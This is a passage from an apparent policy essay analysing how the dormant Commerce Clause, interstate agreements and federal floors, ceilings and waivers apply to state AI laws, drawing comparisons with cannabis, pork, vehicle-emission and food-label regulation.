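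This approach gives companies little reason to relocate, but it doesn't stop residents from getting the product elsewhere. A Californian can buy pork in Reno that is banned from sale in California, and a New Yorker can use a VPN to reach a service that is blocked in New York.

### How states sealed their cannabis markets

Cannabis states went further than California did with pork. They shut out other states' cannabis, and many also barred owners from other states. The dormant Commerce Clause would normally forbid both. In 2005, the Supreme Court struck down Michigan and New York laws that let local wineries ship to customers more freely than out-of-state wineries could. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the clause also protects cannabis businesses.

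| Court | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First Circuit, 2022 | Maine required officers and directors of medical dispensaries to live in the state | Unconstitutional |
| Second Circuit, 2025 | New York favored license applicants with marijuana convictions under New York law | Unconstitutional |
| Ninth Circuit, 2026 | Washington and Sacramento limited some store licenses to current or former residents | Allowed |

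The First Circuit decided that an interstate market in medical cannabis existed despite the federal ban, and that Maine was protecting its residents from competition in that market. One judge dissented, according to Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Law Week Jan. 2026 Circuit Split Review* (2026). In the Second Circuit's *Variscite NY Four, LLC v. New York State Cannabis Control Board* (2025), New York tried to justify its preference for in-state applicants by citing the federal ban on interstate trafficking. Mondaq's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects Preferences for In-State Cannabis Applicants* reports that the judges answered that the preference "does not inhibit interstate marijuana traffic" and instead helps the industry grow.

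The Ninth Circuit case began when Kenneth Gay, a Michigan resident, applied through his companies for cannabis licenses in Washington State and Sacramento, and both turned him down because of where he had lived. In *Peridot Tree WA, Inc. v. WA State LCB*, Judge Daniel Bress (2026) refused to extend the dormant Commerce Clause to "a drug market that Congress has declared illegal." The Supreme Court had told judges to use the doctrine cautiously, and he saw no reason to use it to create a right to engage in trade that federal law prohibits.

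Bress's reasoning is simpler, but it lets a state protect local businesses because of a federal ban that the state is helping them ignore. It also looks weaker for medical cannabis since April 2026, when the Justice Department legalized sales by federally registered dispensaries. In May, Gay's lawyers asked the Supreme Court for more time to seek review in *Peridot Tree WA, Inc. v. Washington State Liquor and Cannabis Control Board*, partly to see whether the government would reschedule recreational cannabis too (Jensen and DeVeaux 2026).

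All three cases concern who may own a cannabis business. Jensen and DeVeaux say that theirs does not raise the question of whether a state may stop cannabis at its border. Robert Mikos, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, argued in 2021 that the dormant Commerce Clause already forbids states from doing so as well. But state markets have stayed closed to one another largely because few companies have a reason to sue, since a company that won would still commit a federal crime by shipping cannabis into another state.

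Sealing a market kept licensed companies from shipping into it, but it didn't stop shoppers or smugglers. A state's ability to seal its market also depends on federal prohibition. In June 2026 a federal judge blocked Ohio for 14 days from enforcing a licensing rule against out-of-state makers of hemp products, because the rule probably discriminated against them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Out-of-State Hemp Product Makers Cleared to Sell Goods in Ohio* (2026). Once most of those products count as marijuana under the new federal definition, Ohio could use the Ninth Circuit's argument.

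No state can use that argument for AI, because AI is legal nationwide. New York could not require chatbots to run on servers in the state or give local developers easier rules. This limit matters little for New York's chatbot law, which is meant to protect teenagers from certain features no matter who makes the chatbot.

### Do state AI laws burden interstate commerce?

The best-known early rulings on state AI laws decided other questions. In March 2026, a federal judge refused xAI's request to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Its suit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images rests on the First Amendment, according to AI Challenge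 Watch.

In X.AI's challenge to Minnesota's AI nudification ban, a judge found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State," according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that an appeals court put the ban on hold at one point in the dispute.

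Colorado's legislature replaced the state's 2024 act before a court ruled on its merits. President Trump's December 2025 order had suggested an argument based on interstate commerce, but Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that the Justice Department's complaint against Colorado did not mention interstate effects. Government lawyers may have thought their equal-protection argument was more likely to succeed.

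A case about websites may produce a relevant ruling sooner. In July 2026 a federal judge let NetChoice, a technology trade group, add a Commerce Clause claim to its challenge to Maryland's online child-safety law. NetChoice argues that a website must either collect data on where its visitors live or apply Maryland's rules outside Maryland, according to MLex's *NetChoice can add commerce clause claim in Maryland Kids Code challenge* (2026). The judge has not ruled on this argument, which chatbot companies could also make against New York's law.

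#### The case against the state laws

Perault and Ramaswamy make the fullest argument that some state AI laws go too far. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, so their employer would benefit if courts agreed. They argue that AI developers lack the choices that saved California's pork law:

- **Leaving the state.** A developer that releases an open-weight model can't keep it out of New York, because anyone can download it and offer it there.
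- **Making two versions.** A safety disclosure describes the whole model, so a company can't write one that covers only its New York risks.
- **Raising prices.** Many chatbots are free, and a startup that charges more than its larger rivals may lose its customers.

They also doubt that the laws bring much benefit to offset these costs, since in their view a malicious developer could complete all the paperwork and still release a harmful product.

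Some of their examples are out of date. They wrote in September 2025 about Colorado's 2024 act and the original RAISE Act, which could have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. New York has since dropped that provision, and a startup with less than $500 million in revenue can't be fined under any of the three frontier acts.

The cost argument is weak for the companies that can be fined. The pork producers lost even though they claimed their costs would rise by 9.2 percent. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, 9.2 percent of revenue is $46 million a year, and the required frameworks, reports and audits are unlikely to cost nearly that much.

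The argument about open-weight models is stronger. A developer fined because a stranger had installed its model in New York could fairly argue that it had no way to withdraw from the state. That gives courts another reason to read New York's act as covering only developers that offer their models there.

#### The case for them

Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that critics rely on an outdated understanding of the internet. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge struck down a New York law on online material harmful to minors. Websites could not then tell where their visitors were, so following New York's law meant following it everywhere. Companies can now estimate users' locations, verify their ages and turn features off state by state. In support, the essay cites the Supreme Court's 2025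 ruling upholding Texas's age checks for pornography sites, in which the Court recognized how much the internet had changed.

That ruling was about free speech, so it doesn't settle the commerce question. Minnesota offers more direct evidence that AI companies can adapt to one state's law. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI had already changed its Grok chatbot in the state before the September ruling. A company that has turned off a feature in one state will have difficulty persuading a judge that it can't do so.

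The frontier acts and laws on chatbot features will probably survive a Commerce Clause challenge. A rule on training data would be a closer case, because following it in one state would change the model everywhere. A state that applied its law to a company with no users or business there would probably lose.

### Agreements between states

In 2023, Washington joined Oregon and California in passing a law that would allow cannabis trade with other states. None of the three has begun trading, because the federal government has neither legalized the trade nor agreed to tolerate it. The April 2026 order left state markets closed to one another.

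California would also allow trade if its attorney general issued an opinion that trade would not expose the state to significant legal risk. California's cannabis regulator asked for that opinion in January 2023, but no trade followed. An agreement might also need Congress's consent, which the Constitution requires for compacts that increase states' power at the federal government's expense.

The three states would also need another state willing to buy their cannabis. All three grow plenty, so they would gain most from selling to states with higher prices, such as Illinois. Growers in those states would probably oppose an agreement because they would face cheaper competition. If trade did begin, it would shrink the price gaps that make smuggling profitable.

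Regulators can cooperate without federal permission. State officials formed the Cannabis Regulators Association in 2020 to share information and work toward common standards. The association can draft a model standard, but each state has to write it into its own rules. States have been slow to adopt even a shared warning symbol. They had already written their own rules, and because companies couldn't ship between states, they gained little from matching a neighbor's.

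#### Common AI laws

State legislators have tried two ways of writing common AI laws. A multistate working group led by James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, developed ideas for regulating automated decisions before any state had passed such a law. Colorado's 2024 act came out of that effort, but no other state had passed a comparable law by September 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025). With the frontier acts, California passed a modest law first, and New York and Illinois then copied its definitions with the support of the largest developers.

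Legislators seem to adopt a common text more readily when it places few requirements on companies, so a state that wants a demanding rule may have trouble getting other states to adopt it.

When states adopt the same text, companies can comply more cheaply and have less reason to leave a state or ask Congress to override its law. A common text does little about access leakage unless every state adopts it. Idaho's cannabis ban would work better if Washington and Oregon banned cannabis too, because few Idahoans would drive farther to buy it. But if New Jersey and Connecticut adopted New York's chatbot rules, a New York teenager could still avoid them by setting her VPN to Wyoming at no extra cost.

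States could also accept one another's filings. More than forty states already have a compact that lets life insurers submit many new products once for approval in all of them. New York and Illinois could accept the same incident report, or New York could recognize an Illinois audit. Companies would have less duplicate work, but a lenient auditor's mistakes would affect more states.

Joint enforcement would help more with small apps. Eight states jointly sued OpenAI in October 2026, and they could also divide the work of finding obscure chatbot companies. But they would still struggle to collect fines from overseas providers.

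### Floors, ceilings and waivers

Congress could set a rule for all fifty states. The rule could be a floor that states may exceed, like the federal minimum wage. It could also be a ceiling, which replaces state laws, including stricter ones. Congress could also offer waivers that let a state depart from the federal rule if it meets certain conditions.

Extending the earlier VPN example shows how a floor and a ceiling differ. Suppose again that New York users value the restricted features at between $0 and $20 a month, that getting around the state's law costs $8 a month, and that harm is proportional to the value users place on the features. New York bars all the features and New Jersey bars none. Now suppose Congress bars features that account for half of the total value to each user.

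| | Harm prevented in New York | Harm prevented in New Jersey |
|---|---|---|
| New York's law alone | 16% | 0% |
| Federal ceiling | 50% | 50% |
| Federal floor, with New York's law on top | 82% | 50% |

The federal floor makes New York's own law more effective. A New Yorker who connects through New Jersey now regains only half of what she lost, worth at most $10 a month. About 20 percent of users would pay $8 for that, down from 60 percent. Those users account for 36 percent of the harm from the features that Congress did not restrict, or 18 percent of the original total.

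The ceiling also prevents more harm than New York's law alone, though it bars half as much, because New Yorkers can't get around it by connecting through another state. But if New York checked locations well enough to raise the cost of getting around its law to $14, that law would prevent 49 percent of the harm by itself. With even better checks, replacing the law with the ceiling would leave New Yorkers less protected. How much protection a strict state loses under a ceiling therefore depends on how easily people could get around its law.

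These invented figures leave out overseas providers and downloaded models, which would weaken a federal rule as well as a state one. They also depend on Congress banning something worth banning. A federal ceiling that imposed no duties on companies would prevent nothing, and New York would lose its 16 percent.

States could still set different rules above a federal floor, so a floor wouldn't satisfy companies that want a single national standard. A federal ceiling would remove those differences, so companies would have no reason to move a laboratory to another state for looser rules. They could still reclassify their products to avoid regulation, and a loose federal definition would create the same loophole in every state, as the 2018 definition of hemp did.

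#### What Congress has done before

Fu and Phillips-Robins found that when Congress overrode state laws on earlier technologies, including aircraft, nuclear power and genetically modified food, it usually did so because conflicting rules were splitting a national industry, one state was about to impose its rule on everyone, or the subject needed federal expertise. Congress typically replaced the state laws with a federal rule, and it rarely took over a whole policy area.

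California issued the country's first limits on vehicle emissions in the early 1960s. Manufacturers argued that California was a special case, and they asked for national standards only after states such as New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own limits. In 1967 Congress overrode state emission rules but let California seek waivers.

Food labels offer two precedents for replacing state rules with a federal one. Around 1990 Congress replaced differing state nutrition labels with a strict federal one and let states enforce it but not change it. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect in 2016, President Obama signed a much weaker federal law that replaced it. No other state had such a law in force, but about half were considering one.

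Any state that moves far ahead of the others on AI risks repeating Vermont's experience. Illinois is the closest now, as the only state with an audit requirement. But the audit costs a large developer much less than new labels cost food companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill.

When Fu and Phillips-Robins wrote in September 2025, they saw no conflict between state laws on model development and thought Colorado the only possible outlier. Three states have since passed frontier acts, and Colorado has replaced its law. The frontier acts differ in deadlines and fines, but a company can comply with all of them at once, so the conflict that would justify federal action is still mostly absent. Expertise is a better argument for federal action, because federal agencies can judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and few states could hire the staff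 to do it.

Fu and Phillips-Robins also note that Congress cannot simply forbid states to legislate. The Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that a preemptive law must regulate private parties. The Court accepted a 1978 law that stopped states from regulating airline fares because the law gave airlines a right to set their own. A federal ban on state AI laws might survive, even without federal AI rules, if Congress wrote it as a similar right for developers.

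Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, accepts that frontier development is mostly a federal matter but wants Congress to proceed in small steps. For example, a federal transparency rule would displace only state transparency laws. He suggests limiting preemption to two years, since ChatGPT was less than three years old when he wrote. Preemption would last three years under the draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June. A short period lets states respond if the federal rule fails, but companies would have to prepare for the state laws to return.

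#### Waivers for cannabis and AI

In 2015 the law professor Erwin Chemerinsky and three colleagues proposed letting states opt out of the federal cannabis ban. A state would have to show that its rules met federal criteria, such as keeping cannabis from minors and out of other states. State law would then govern cannabis in that state, and the federal ban would continue elsewhere. The proposal would have given businesses the legal security that the Cole memo did not.

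A waiver system would also have given states a reason to control diversion, because a state that could lose its waiver would have to watch how much cannabis its growers shipped out of state. Waivers would do little about people who cross state lines to buy cannabis, since Idaho could keep its ban and its residents could still drive to Oregon.

A state would want a waiver to regulate AI more strictly than the federal rule does, like the one California got for cars. Congress could set a national rule and allow one stricter alternative that any state could adopt. Fu and Phillips-Robins observe that carmakers adapted to two standards, but not to more. Two AI standards would be much easier to follow than fifty, but a teenager in a strict state could still use a VPN to reach the version of a product offered in a looser state.

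A state with a waiver depends on the federal government to respect it. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions of Congress that canceled three of California's waivers for vehicle emissions, and California sued. If Congress had passed a statute letting states adopt the stricter standard, federal officials could not have withdrawn that option so easily, though a later Congress still could.

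#### Helping strict states enforce their own laws

Congress could also support a state's rule without replacing it. In 1913 the Webb-Kenyon Act prohibited shipping alcohol into a state in violation of that state's law, which helped dry states enforce their bans against out-of-state sellers. The PACT Act of 2010 requires remote cigarette sellers to follow the laws of the customer's state. It also bars delivery companies from carrying packages for sellers on a federal list of violators.

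A similar AI law could require app stores and payment companies to drop chatbot providers that ignore court orders in a user's state. This would affect some of the overseas companies that a state can't fine. It would also give state courts power over what people elsewhere can use, unless app stores and payment companies could cut off a provider in one state only. People who had already downloaded a model could keep using it without an app store or payment company.
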